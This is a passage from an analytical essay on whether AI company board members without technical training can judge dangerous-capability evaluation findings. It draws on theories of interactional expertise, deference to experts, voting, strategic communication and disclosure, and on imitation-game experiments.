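Committees are important to the theory. Collins told Crease that science would be impossible without interactional expertise, since managers and peer reviewers constantly make decisions in areas where they have no training. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), he adds that he sat in on committees that made technical decisions about gravitational-wave physics, some of them at a high level in the National Science Foundation, a major US funder of research. People at these meetings talked, and at most reported the results of calculations. Nobody did calculations or experiments there, so someone with only interactional expertise could have followed everything.

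This is encouraging for mixed committees, but these committees served a scientific field, and their members presumably knew a good deal of science. Collins and Evans argued in 2002 that running a scientific project takes more than fluency. A good manager usually also has what they call referred expertise, an understanding of what research involves that comes from having done original work in a related science. One physicist complained to Collins that his project manager still didn't understand the basic work after two years in the job. The physicist may have been unfair, but two years of full-time management brings far more contact with the work than a director gets.

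In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) also concede that they can't clearly classify committee members and peer reviewers, who rely mainly on interactional expertise but plainly contribute to the technical work.

### Judging the experts instead of the evidence

Someone who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge the person who makes it. Collins and Evans describe several ways to do this, most of which need little or no technical knowledge.

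| Form of judgment | What it relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | Ordinary knowledge of people and society | A newspaper reader knows that scientists have given up on cold fusion |
| Local discrimination | Experience of a particular institution or place | People living near the Sellafield nuclear site doubt its reassurances because it has been less than open before |
| Technical connoisseurship | Experience of using a product or paying for the work | A householder can see whether a tiler has done a good job |
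| Downward discrimination | Knowing a little more than the speaker | Someone with basic science rejects a claim that genetically modified crops must be radioactive |
| Referred discrimination | Experience of experts in another field | A manager expects scientists to oversell the approach they favour |

Collins and colleagues think ubiquitous discrimination is too unreliable to count as a technical contribution. They now treat referred discrimination as one half of referred expertise. The other half is using technical knowledge from one field in another, which requires interactional expertise in the new field.

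A machine-learning professor on a company's board would look like its expert. If he runs evaluations himself, he has contributory expertise in them. If he works on something else, such as image recognition, Collins and Evans would treat him as an ordinary citizen, as they do other scientists outside their specialism. This is probably too harsh, since he would know what contamination is and why ten runs are too few. But he may never have tried to elicit a dangerous ability from a model, and he may know no virology. The other directors might still defer to him on both subjects.

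A security official is more like the Cumbrian sheep farmers Collins and Evans discuss. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the farmers' hills in the north of England, and government scientists advised them on managing their sheep. The scientists needed the farmers' knowledge of how sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the hills, but were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise of their own. They also argue that two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one understands the other's language. On a board, the company's testers could therefore learn enough about real attackers from the official to design better tests, without her first having to learn how to run one. This depends on the testers' willingness to listen, and they may be as reluctant as the scientists were.

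A lawyer who has spent years questioning expert witnesses should have some referred discrimination. If she has also served on the board for a while, she knows whether the company's earlier assurances held up, which gives her local discrimination. Collins and colleagues take local discrimination seriously because it can expose dishonest or careless technical work, as whistle-blowers often do. The lawyer could discover that testers had skipped a required step, though probably not that they had prompted the model badly.

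A public health executive's relevant knowledge would vary most from one finding to the next. If he trained in epidemiology, he could probably read an uplift trial better than many software engineers, and managing outbreaks would have taught him how experts behave when they disagree under pressure. But he would be no better equipped than the lawyer to judge a report on browser attacks.

All four have more standing on how much risk to accept. Collins and Evans separate the technical phase of a decision, which concerns what is true, from the political phase, which concerns what people want. Expertise qualifies a person for the technical phase, while citizens and stakeholders belong in the political phase. Decision-makers may reject expert advice, but they must not misrepresent how strongly the experts agree. A board that followed this rule could release a model against its testers' advice, but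 it could not record in the minutes that the testers had found the model safe. The separation doesn't settle who should sit on the board, because the people most at risk from a dangerous model did not choose the directors.

### Objections and replies

Critics soon complained that the category was too broad. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins had weakened a valuable idea by putting activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. A board has the same problem if it counts a director who reads widely about AI and a former head of testing as equally "technical".

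The philosopher Mads Goddiksen thought the definitions were unclear. According to Reyes-Galindo and Duarte, he asked whether helping to solve a problem just by talking to scientists makes someone a contributory expert. He also distinguished speaking a field's language from being able to pass for one of its members, and argued that students acquire a basic form of interactional expertise from textbooks and teaching assistants, with little contact with leading researchers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accept that learners go through such a stage, and that it helps them follow specialists who are willing to make an effort. But they think people at this stage are much more likely to misjudge which papers matter. A director with some basic training could therefore follow a patient explanation, but she should not expect to notice when it relies on a discredited method.

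In *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise* (2014), Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy argue for a looser definition for a different reason. They object to the emphasis on passing for a specialist because they think outsiders are valuable mainly for what they see differently. Their best example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and got the rules of clinical trials changed. Researchers had assumed that they must show a drug to be safe before anyone could prescribe it. The activists pointed out that this made little sense for patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment. These activists might well have failed a test of sounding like medical researchers, since they spoke differently and openly criticised the profession. Under Plaisance and Kennedy's definition, people have interactional expertise if they have spent time among the experts and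 can "interact interestingly" with them, a phrase from the 2002 paper.

Collins and Evans replied that they had never required anyone to pass such a test, and that interactional expertise comes in degrees. But they feared that the looser definition would produce "interactional expertise lite", which anyone with strong views could claim. Their example was parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents cared deeply and had watched their children closely, but they had not spent time among vaccine researchers and could not tell which papers to ignore. Collins and Evans would welcome more outsiders in many decisions, usually because they bring some other expertise or the question is political.

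Possible checks on a claim to interactional expertise include how long the person has spent talking with the core specialists and whether the person can tell credible publications from the rest without an explanation. A company could easily use the second check on its directors by giving each of them ten papers on evaluation methods, asking which ones the field takes seriously, and comparing the answers with those of testers from several organisations.

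The reply deals well with the vaccine case, but it doesn't establish how much expertise is enough for a committee. A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) had already raised this problem and complained that the theory works best when a single specialism is clearly relevant. A capability finding may involve machine learning, virology and network security, each with its own language. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* sets a more modest standard for humanities scholars working alongside laboratory scientists. They need to know enough to ask questions that make the scientists think about ethics and society, but they don't need to become fluent. Most directors could reach that level, which would make them useful in a meeting, but they would still have to trust somebody else to judge whether the answers were right.

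### Could a director learn the language?

Collins described acquiring interactional expertise as "the job of months or years of interaction" in a 2004 paper that Plaisance and Kennedy quote. He spent about ten intense years among physicists, though one or two years is more usual for such research. As an illustration, a sociologist who talks to specialists for ten hours a week over a 48-week working year spends 480 hours with them. A director who attends four two-hour briefings a year would need 60 years to match that. A director with a relevant background would learn faster, but an hour of briefing teaches less than an hour of conversation with specialists, because staff prepare briefings for outsiders and leave out most of the arguments they have with one another.

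Spending half a day a week in the testers' own meetings would cut the total to about two and a half years. Few directors could spare the time, so a committee might do better to employ someone full-time to attend. Collins and Evans recommend something similar for groups like the sheep farmers, who could have had someone fluent in the scientists' language represent them. The committee's adviser would need to answer to the committee and not to the head of testing.

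Outsiders may be able to learn the language of dangerous capability evaluation even though the field is young and unsettled. Collins learned to talk to gravitational-wave physicists before they had detected a single wave, when they still disagreed bitterly about how to do it. The speed of change is more of a concern, because a hacking test can become useless as soon as a model scores 100 percent on it, whereas LIGO's detectors took years to build. Collins and Evans believe that fluency fades without regular contact with practitioners, and they would exclude even former specialists whose knowledge is out of date. A director who left a testing team two years ago might therefore need to start learning again.

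Secrecy is less of an obstacle for directors than for outsiders, because a company can let its own board see almost anything. But directors may hear only one company's version of the field. Collins, by contrast, travelled to conferences around the world and talked to physicists who disagreed with one another. His challenge to Barish drew on the doubts of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. A director who learns only from the company's staff would probably pick up their opinions along with their vocabulary, including which outside critics they think are worth reading.

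Plaisance lists loss of critical distance as a possible drawback of immersion. Long contact can also make people more sceptical, as it did for residents near Sellafield, but they did not work for the site or sit on its board. Regular conversations with government testers, outside evaluators and employees who disagreed with a finding would reduce the risk of losing critical distance. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism to its board goes a small way towards this, although reading an objection is not the same as arguing with the person who made it.

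A director short of time may well turn to an AI assistant. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) doubt this can work, because they think specialists learn what not to read through face-to-face contact. They gave two custom versions of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers each and told them to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists then gave each answer to eleven questions a mark out of ten. The ordinary version, GPT-5.1, scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the altered versions never scored above 2. The altered versions were still fluent, and the team members who weren't physicists could not have told them from the ordinary version without help.

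Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of their own. But the altered versions went wrong because of the documents and instructions they had, and a better model could follow bad instructions just as fluently. If a company gives its directors an assistant that relies on the company's own risk reports, the directors could learn to discuss the findings well without hearing the best objection to them.

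## Models of deference and unequal information

Most directors will never become fluent in dangerous capability evaluation, so they will have to trust much of what they hear about it. Philosophers have asked when such trust is reasonable, and economists have modelled how much a decision-maker can learn from advisers who want a different decision. Their reasoning applies quite directly to a board that hears from its own testers, although neither group had AI companies in mind.

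### When deference is rational

The philosopher John Hardwig defended deference in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Suppose a tester has good evidence that a model can't help anyone make a virus. A director hasn't seen the evidence and couldn't follow it, but she has good reason to think the tester did the work needed to establish the claim. By Hardwig's argument, she also has good reason to believe it. Her reason is about the tester and adds no evidence about the model, but it is a better basis for belief than her own guess. If she insisted on checking everything herself, she would run out of time and end up with cruder beliefs.

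Scientists defer to each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took another 50. Five groups then split the analysis, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues got a particular number. A long system card is probably similar, since the person who ran the virology trial may be unable to check the browser attacks.

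Hardwig argues that a layperson may raise objections but must let the experts judge them, because only experts can tell whether an objection is any good. A committee that followed this rule would have little to do on questions of evidence. But Hardwig makes an exception for experts who have an interest in the outcome, refuse to admit a mistake, cover for colleagues or give in to pressure. He thinks suspicions of such faults matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves.

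The exception usually applies at an AI company, because the testers work for an organisation that wants to release the model. The director therefore has grounds for suspicion but no way to resolve it. Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief, if they can, when experts disagree. A board can do this, but it cannot avoid making a decision about the release, because waiting delays it.

### Five sources of evidence, inside one company

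Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, objected to Hardwig's description of this trust as blind. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman imagines a novice who must choose between two rival experts without being able to judge their subject. He lists five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- the arguments the experts make
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
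- their interests and biases
- their track records

In *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian policy makers, Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) turned a similar list into questions and recommended using them together, since each has weaknesses.

Goldman describes a novice who hears from two experts who disagree. A board that hears only from the head of testing has just one expert, so it can't use some of Goldman's sources of evidence for judging experts until someone presents the other side.

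Goldman accepts that a novice usually can't assess an expert's technical premises, but the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. He regards this as a fair sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is more wary of speed and polish, because a well-coached witness has both. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism to its board gives directors arguments to compare, whereas a board that receives only a finished briefing can judge little except how polished the briefing is.

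Credentials are the easiest evidence to share under confidentiality, since a company can show the board a tester's CV without revealing its data. But they show only that the tester is generally competent, and the board needs to know whether this particular test was done well. Even an excellent virologist may run a poor test if given only three days and a badly configured model.

Interests are easy to discover but don't help a director choose between two employees of the same company. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The sponsors may have chosen different drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole difference. The study still suggests that a board should give more credence to findings that hurt the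 company. OpenAI's August statement that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra went against the company's interests, although such an announcement also advertises how powerful a model is.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Testers also make predictions that a layperson can check later, for example that a government institute will reach the same result or that safeguards will hold for the first month. The committee could keep its own list of these predictions despite secrecy. The list would be least informative about false negatives, because a mistaken claim that a model lacks a capability won't show up in the testers' record unless someone later gets the model to demonstrate it.

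*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* rejects Goldman's approach and argues that novices who try to choose between experts won't reliably reach better-justified judgments. If that is right, a director who worked through the five sources might become more confident without becoming more accurate. How often this happens is an empirical question, which is partly why the experiments on lay judgment matter.

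### Anderson's more hopeful account

Anderson (2011) argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that a person with a high-school education and access to the web can usually work out whom to believe about science. The person first ranks speakers by expertise, from laypeople up to the leaders of the field. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations out of context, and checks whether the speakers answer their critics. Finally, she checks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

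Readers need very little knowledge to check whether someone answers critics. Anderson imagines an evolution denier who says that no transitional fossils exist. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not answered the palaeontologist.

Anderson tried her method on climate change. Starting from Wikipedia, she quickly found a survey in which 97 percent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also found that most of the prominent dissenting scientists had never published their dissent in a peer-reviewed journal.

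A company's unreleased model is a much harder case than climate science. Thousands of scientists have studied the climate and argued about it in public, whereas only a few people, mostly colleagues, may have tested the model. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until experts reach a consensus, but experts will rarely reach one on a new model in time. She also distrusts people who refuse to share data or methods without good reason. AI companies have a good security reason to refuse, so a director can't tell from secrecy alone whether they are hiding a weak test.

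Non-specialists can still check whether an objection received a real reply. A lawyer could read an internal criticism of a risk report, find the testers' response and see that it only repeats the original conclusion. To do this, she needs the objections in writing, with the name of whoever had to answer them.

Even a workable test does little good if people don't apply it fairly. Anderson describes a study by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which participants judged whether authors with strong academic credentials were trustworthy experts. When the authors were quoted as saying that global warming was a high risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them, but only 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors were quoted as calling the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 percent. Directors who already disagree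 about whether AI is dangerous may disagree in the same way about who counts as an expert. A committee could reduce the problem by choosing its outside advisers before it knows what they will say.

### Five votes and one briefing

Committees often vote, and there is a well-known mathematical argument for doing so. The Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, says that a majority is more reliable than any one member if all the members are equally reliable, are right more often than not and make their errors independently. If each of five members is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least three are right is

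10*p*^3(1 − *p*)^2 + 5*p*^4(1 − *p*) + *p*^5

With *p* = 0.65 this comes to 0.76. The table compares it with other ways of deciding.

| How the committee decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| Majority of five independent members, each right 65% of the time | 76% |
| Five members who all follow one briefing | The same as the briefing |
| Majority of one 90% expert and four 65% members | 84% |
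| Everyone defers to the 90% expert | 90% |
| Everyone defers to the expert unless all four others disagree | 90.4% |

Matching the single expert would take 17 independent members who are each right 65 percent of the time. When the committee contains such an expert, an ordinary vote wastes some of what he knows, because three mistaken colleagues can outvote him. The best rule lets the others overrule him only when they all disagree with him, and it is only slightly more accurate than following the expert alone.

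This is a strong argument for deference, but it assumes that the members know who the expert is. If they followed one of the five at random, they would be right only 70 percent of the time and would do better to vote. Deference beats the majority vote only if they have at least a 77 percent chance of picking the right person. A board could easily mistake a machine-learning professor who has never run an evaluation for the expert.

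The briefing is a more common problem. If it is right 80 percent of the time, five members who follow it are also right 80 percent of the time, which is slightly better than voting independently at 65 percent. The danger is that a unanimous vote looks like five opinions when it is only one. Goldman proves the general point with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both say that a model is safe. The strength of their combined evidence is

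[P(X says safe | safe) / P(X says safe | unsafe)] × [P(Y agrees | X says safe, safe) / P(Y agrees | X says safe, unsafe)]

The second ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing, whenever Y is equally likely to agree whether X is right or wrong. This is true if Y always follows X, and also if Y agrees only 40 percent of the time in both cases. Suppose a director thinks a model is as likely to be safe as not, and a tester who is right 80 percent of the time calls it safe. She should now be 80 percent confident that it is safe. If an equally good tester independently reached the same answer, her confidence should rise to 94 percent. If the second opinion came from a colleague who had only read the first tester's report and trusted it, her confidence should stay at 80 percent.

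A second opinion is worth having if its author could have caught an error in the first. An outside evaluator might run separate tests, or a critic inside the company might check the testers' reasoning for flaws. The committee can find out which of these happened without understanding the tests. It should also ask whether the outside evaluator used the same prompting methods as the company's testers, because then both could miss the same capability.

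The voting model omits discussion and treats all mistakes as equally bad. A committee worried about missing dangerous models might let any one member block a release. With five independent members who are each right 65 percent of the time, this rule would stop 99.5 percent of dangerous models but also 88 percent of safe ones. The model also leaves out the possibility that members might then stop objecting for fear of causing needless delays.

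### Advice from people who want a different decision

In the voting model, everybody wants the right answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a slightly different outcome. Economists call this cheap talk because the adviser can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The staff know the exact figure, and the committee chooses how seriously to treat it. The committee wants to treat the risk at its true figure, but the staff want it treated as 0.1 lower, so they would like a risk of 0.8 to be treated as 0.7. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the committee's choice and the choice that side wanted.

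If the committee believed any number it heard, staff who saw 0.8 would report 0.7. The committee would know this and add 0.1 to every report, so the staff would subtract more. Exact figures therefore can't be trusted, but a vaguer message can. Suppose the staff say "low" when the risk is below some cutoff *c* and "high" when it is above. After "low" the committee's best choice is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and after "high" it is (1 + *c*)/2. The messages are credible only if staff who see a risk of exactly *c* don't mind which they send. What they want, *c* − 0.1, must then lie halfway between the two choices:

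*c* − 0.1 = [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] / 2

The solution is *c* = 0.7. The committee treats the risk as 0.35 after "low" and as 0.85 after "high".

A third message would not be credible. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) show that each range must be shorter than the one below it by four times the gap between the two sides, which is 0.4 here. Three such ranges can't fit between 0 and 1, so the committee can learn at most whether the risk is above or below 0.7. It may learn nothing, because the model also allows an outcome in which the staff's messages don't depend on the risk and the committee ignores them. A gap of 0.05 would allow up to three messages and a gap of 0.01 up to seven, but with a gap of 0.25 or more the committee can't learn anything from the staff.

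An alarming report is more precise here than a reassuring one. "High" places the risk between 0.7 and 1, while "low" could mean anything from almost no risk to 0.69. A board whose staff lean towards release should therefore ask more questions after a reassuring report than after an alarming one, although directors short of time will probably do the opposite.

The committee might do better to let the staff decide than to ask for their advice. With the two messages, its average loss is about 0.031. If the staff decided, their decisions would always be 0.1 too low, and the committee's loss would be only 0.01. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows more generally that a decision-maker should hand control to a better-informed adviser when their disagreement is small relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the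 decision-maker worse off unless the disagreement is extreme. If the gap in the example were above about 0.29, the committee would do better to ignore the staff and assume an average risk than to let them decide.

Dessein's result is a problem for anyone who wants a board to oversee releases, but it depends on the board having a full range of responses. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies a yes-or-no choice. An uninformed decision-maker who follows her adviser's recommendation then gets the same outcome as if she had let the adviser decide. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that half of all AI models are safe, that the committee gains as much from releasing a safe one as it loses from releasing a dangerous one, and that the staff gain twice as much from a safe release. The staff would then recommend releasing 44 percent of dangerous models, compared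 with 25 percent if they applied the committee's standard. The committee would still follow the staff's recommendations, because ignoring them would be worse.

A committee does better when it has some information of its own. Garfagnini and colleagues find that such a committee should ask for advice but make the decision itself. It follows the recommendation when its own evidence is unclear and overrules it when that evidence is strong enough in either direction. This is probably the best theoretical case for giving a committee its own adviser or a separate test. Which model fits depends partly on the options available. Whether to release a model fully is a yes-or-no question, but OpenAI first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group, which is closer to a choice on a scale.

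All these models assume that staff aim only to influence the decision, and that the committee knows how far their aims differ from its own. Real testers may think misleading a board is wrong, and many may worry more about the risk than the directors do. An honest tester who saw 0.8 would report 0.8. A committee that knew its staff were honest could use that figure, but one that wrongly suspected them would add 0.1 and be too cautious.

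### What silence reveals

Testers can often support their claims with evidence, by showing the board a log or demonstrating an attack. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied what happens when people can withhold evidence but can't fake it, and both reached a surprisingly optimistic conclusion.

Suppose a test grades a model's danger from 1 to 5, each grade is equally likely, and the staff want the committee to think the danger is low. If they never showed results, the committee would assume the average, 3, so staff with a 1 or a 2 would show theirs. Silence would then mean a 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so staff with a 3 would show theirs too. That would leave only 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5, so staff with a 4 would also show theirs. Only staff with a 5 would stay silent, and the committee could therefore infer a 5 from silence.

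The argument works only if the committee knows that a result exists. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that it breaks down when the staff might have nothing to show. Suppose the risk is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the staff have a test result with probability *q*. They show any result below a cutoff *t* and otherwise say nothing, as if they had never run the test. The cutoff is the risk the committee assumes when it hears nothing:

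*t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

If there is a 50 percent chance that the staff have a result, *t* is 0.59, so the committee would treat a model with a risk of 0.95 as if its risk were 0.59. Even if the committee is 90 percent sure that a result exists, the staff can hide any result above 0.76.

A director without technical training can check for withheld results by asking for a list of the planned tests before testing starts and confirming afterwards that she has a result for each. Testers sometimes need to add tests, as OpenAI did for Astra, so the list should also record additions and who asked for them. The director would notice if a planned test had no result, but a tester could still run an informal trial and not report a bad result.

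Even a complete list has limits. The argument assumes that staff with good news can prove it, but testers can't prove that a capability is absent. So a company can often withhold proof that a model is dangerous, and a committee can't fully verify the company's assurances that a model is safe.

Both kinds of model oversimplify honesty, since one assumes that lying carries no penalty and the other that it is impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the case in between, where misreporting is possible but carries a penalty. For a tester, the penalty might be a bad conscience, a damaged reputation or legal trouble. Companies can increase it by having named people sign specific claims, since "the testers ran all 30 trials at full settings" is easier to disprove later than "testing was thorough".

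The basic disclosure model also treats the staff as one person, but several people may know about a bad result, and any of them could tell the board. If ten people knew and each had an independent 10 percent chance of speaking up, the board would have a 65 percent chance of hearing about it. Their chances are unlikely to be independent, because they share a manager and may have the same fears about their jobs. A private route to a director would still help, since a tester may be more willing to speak to her than to the press.

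### Who really decides, and what they hear

A board may have the power to stop a release and still have almost no influence on the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It argues that real authority depends on who has the information. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive, but if the directors know only what management has told them, they will usually have no basis for doing so.

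Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give subordinates more real authority, including overload, urgency, lenient rules and having several superiors. Most of these are likely at an AI company around a release. Directors have many other matters to handle, and OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra after only a few days of tests. Having several superiors may weaken oversight because each may leave the checking to the others. This could happen at Anthropic, where the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both receive the company's risk reports.

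More control also has a drawback in this model, because subordinates show more initiative when they have real authority. Testers who expect the board to redo every decision may put less effort into looking for problems nobody asked about, which are the hardest for a director to notice herself. But the model is about incentives in organisations generally, and testers who care about the danger would probably keep looking.

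Making a board tougher and more independent can backfire, as Adams and Ferreira (2007) explain in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who tells the directors more gets better advice, but also enables them to interfere more effectively. Because an independent board monitors more intensively, the chief executive may tell it less. Shareholders can then be better off with a board that is friendly to management. This result is theoretical and doesn't show what AI companies tell their boards.

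Strict directors may make up for some of the lost information by looking for it themselves. *Biased Boards* (2024), a summary of another model on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a trade-off in which an aggressive board has strong incentives to gather information, while a friendly one communicates better with the chief executive. Gathering information works well if the directors can understand what they find. A strict director who can't interpret evaluation logs may learn less from them than a friendly director learns by talking informally with the head of testing, unless the strict director has an adviser who can explain the logs.

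A friendly board may also help less at an AI company than Adams and Ferreira's model suggests. In the model, the chief executive confides in a friendly board because he wants its advice, but most directors have little advice to give about elicitation or virology. He might consult the general about attackers or the lawyer about liability, and share the findings that bear on those questions, but he has less reason to bring them a doubtful test score. In the model, he also chooses what the board hears. If the company's rules send every completed test report to him and the directors at the same time, the board loses much less by being strict.

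## Experiments on individuals judging claims outside their field

An adviser who attends the testers' meetings could explain an evaluation log to a director. The company would still need to know whether the adviser understands the field, and whether the director can tell a sound explanation from an unsound one. Experimenters have studied both abilities, mostly in people judging alone. Participants judged physics answers, courtroom evidence and facts in short stories, not capability findings, so the results apply to boards only by analogy.

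### Passing for a practitioner

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with the imitation game, the parlour game Alan Turing adapted for his test of machine intelligence. A judge sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. Collins tested conversation because committees often make technical decisions by debating them, and he wanted to know how far talk alone could distinguish one kind of expert from another (quoted in Mind Hacks, *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, 2008).

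The first trials were small and used colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Colour-blind people spend their lives talking with people who see colour, so the theory predicts that they will easily pass as seeing colour. People who see colour rarely hear what colour blindness is like, so they should do worse when they pretend to be colour-blind. Most people lack perfect pitch and seldom discuss it with anyone who has it, so they should be easy to catch when they pretend to have it. The results matched the theory. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from its real members, but they could pick out people who were not. Another small trial later compared blind people passing as sighted with sighted people passing as blind, and Collins gives the result as 86 percent to 13.

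Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven questions for Collins and another physicist to answer, and nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The two wrong guesses prove little, since two people choosing at random would both pick Collins a quarter of the time. The seven undecided physicists are better evidence that he had learned the field's language.

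The conditions helped him, though. The test had no mathematical questions, and Collins and Evans acknowledge that they left out personal questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Most of their other results compare groups, so those results provide little evidence about any one person.

A physicist who reviewed their book in Physics World (*Spot the physicist*, 2008) objected to the ban on mathematics. The reviewer had asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a technical paper than a sociologist who had passed the test, because the physicist knows how to handle data and instruments. This objection is serious for a company choosing an adviser, because someone who talks like a tester may still be unable to see that a calculation is wrong,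 and nobody in the imitation game has to find a mistake in a result.

### Recognising a good answer

A second test of Collins is closer to a director's task because it measured the people who marked the answers as well as those who wrote them. By 2015 Collins was spending much less time with the physicists and expected his knowledge to have faded. In the test, reported in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a physicist wrote eight new questions. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several kinds of people then marked the shuffled answers from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total was 32.

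| Who wrote the answers | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

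The specialists marked Collins close to their colleagues and well above the astronomers. The two social scientists with no special knowledge had the answers in front of them but could not tell who knew the subject, and they gave everyone nearly the same mark.

Scientific training alone didn't reliably help the markers. Collins later asked two physicists from another university, a specialist in theoretical optics and a particle physicist, to mark the same answers. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19. A machine-learning professor who has never run an evaluation might tell experts from non-experts, as the first physicist did, or fail to, as the second did, and the rest of the board would not know which.

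The astronomers' low marks are also discouraging for committees. They averaged only 2.4 per answer, not far above "unconvincing", although at least one of them had committee experience in the subject. He did best of the group, and told Collins that he had drawn on seminars, semi-popular articles and papers he had read for peer review and policy committees.

In the table, the two social scientists who knew Collins's work ranked the groups in the same order as the specialists did, so a modest acquaintance with a field may help someone recognise who understands it. Collins separated the physicists from the astronomers even more sharply than the physicists did. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but the marks suggest that an adviser fluent in the field would be much better than an ordinary director at judging who knows the subject.

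Collins also wrongly marked the physicists down on a question about what noise a detector would avoid by being underground. He was sure that the main problem was changing air density, which slightly alters the pull of gravity on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but he had missed that physicists now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. His own answers still scored 25 out of 32, so nobody would have guessed this error from his general fluency. An adviser who has lost touch with the testers could just as confidently tell a board that a sound test is flawed.

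Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of judging in *The Modified Imitation Game*. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges took the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. Some judges were blind, most were sighted people who had little contact with blind people, and 39 were sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around, with 13 years' experience on average. These specialists were roughly like an adviser who knows a practice well without being a practitioner.

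The researchers measured each group's sensitivity, *d*′, which is zero for someone who is guessing. A judge with no bias towards either answer would be right with probability Φ(*d*′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Judges deciding whether a speaker was really blind | *d*′ | Chance of being right, without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 68% |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 | 63% |
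| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 59% |

The specialists came between the other two groups, as the theory would predict, but their advantage over ordinary sighted judges was not statistically significant. With only 39 specialists, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Even the blind judges made many mistakes about an activity they perform themselves, and judges in general tended to call descriptions genuine. Some of their success may not have required understanding. The blind speakers' truthful accounts averaged 338 words and the sighted imitations 184, so someone who simply trusted the longer accounts would have beaten chance. A director might similarly trust a system card because it is long.

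### Judges and planted flaws

Decision-makers sometimes have to assess a technical claim from someone who looks in every way like an expert. In 1992 Joseph Weber, who had claimed the early detections of gravitational waves, wrote to his representatives in Congress that his new theory made the much more expensive LIGO-type detectors a waste of money. Physicists ignored him, but a congressional aide could not have found the error in the theory. Collins concludes that outsiders in this position have to rely on mainstream scientific institutions.

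American trial judges can't always judge claims outside their field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made them responsible for keeping unreliable science away from juries. The ruling's criteria include whether the claim can be tested and proved false, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it. Trial judges are a useful comparison for directors because they are educated and have long experience questioning experts, and most have no scientific training.

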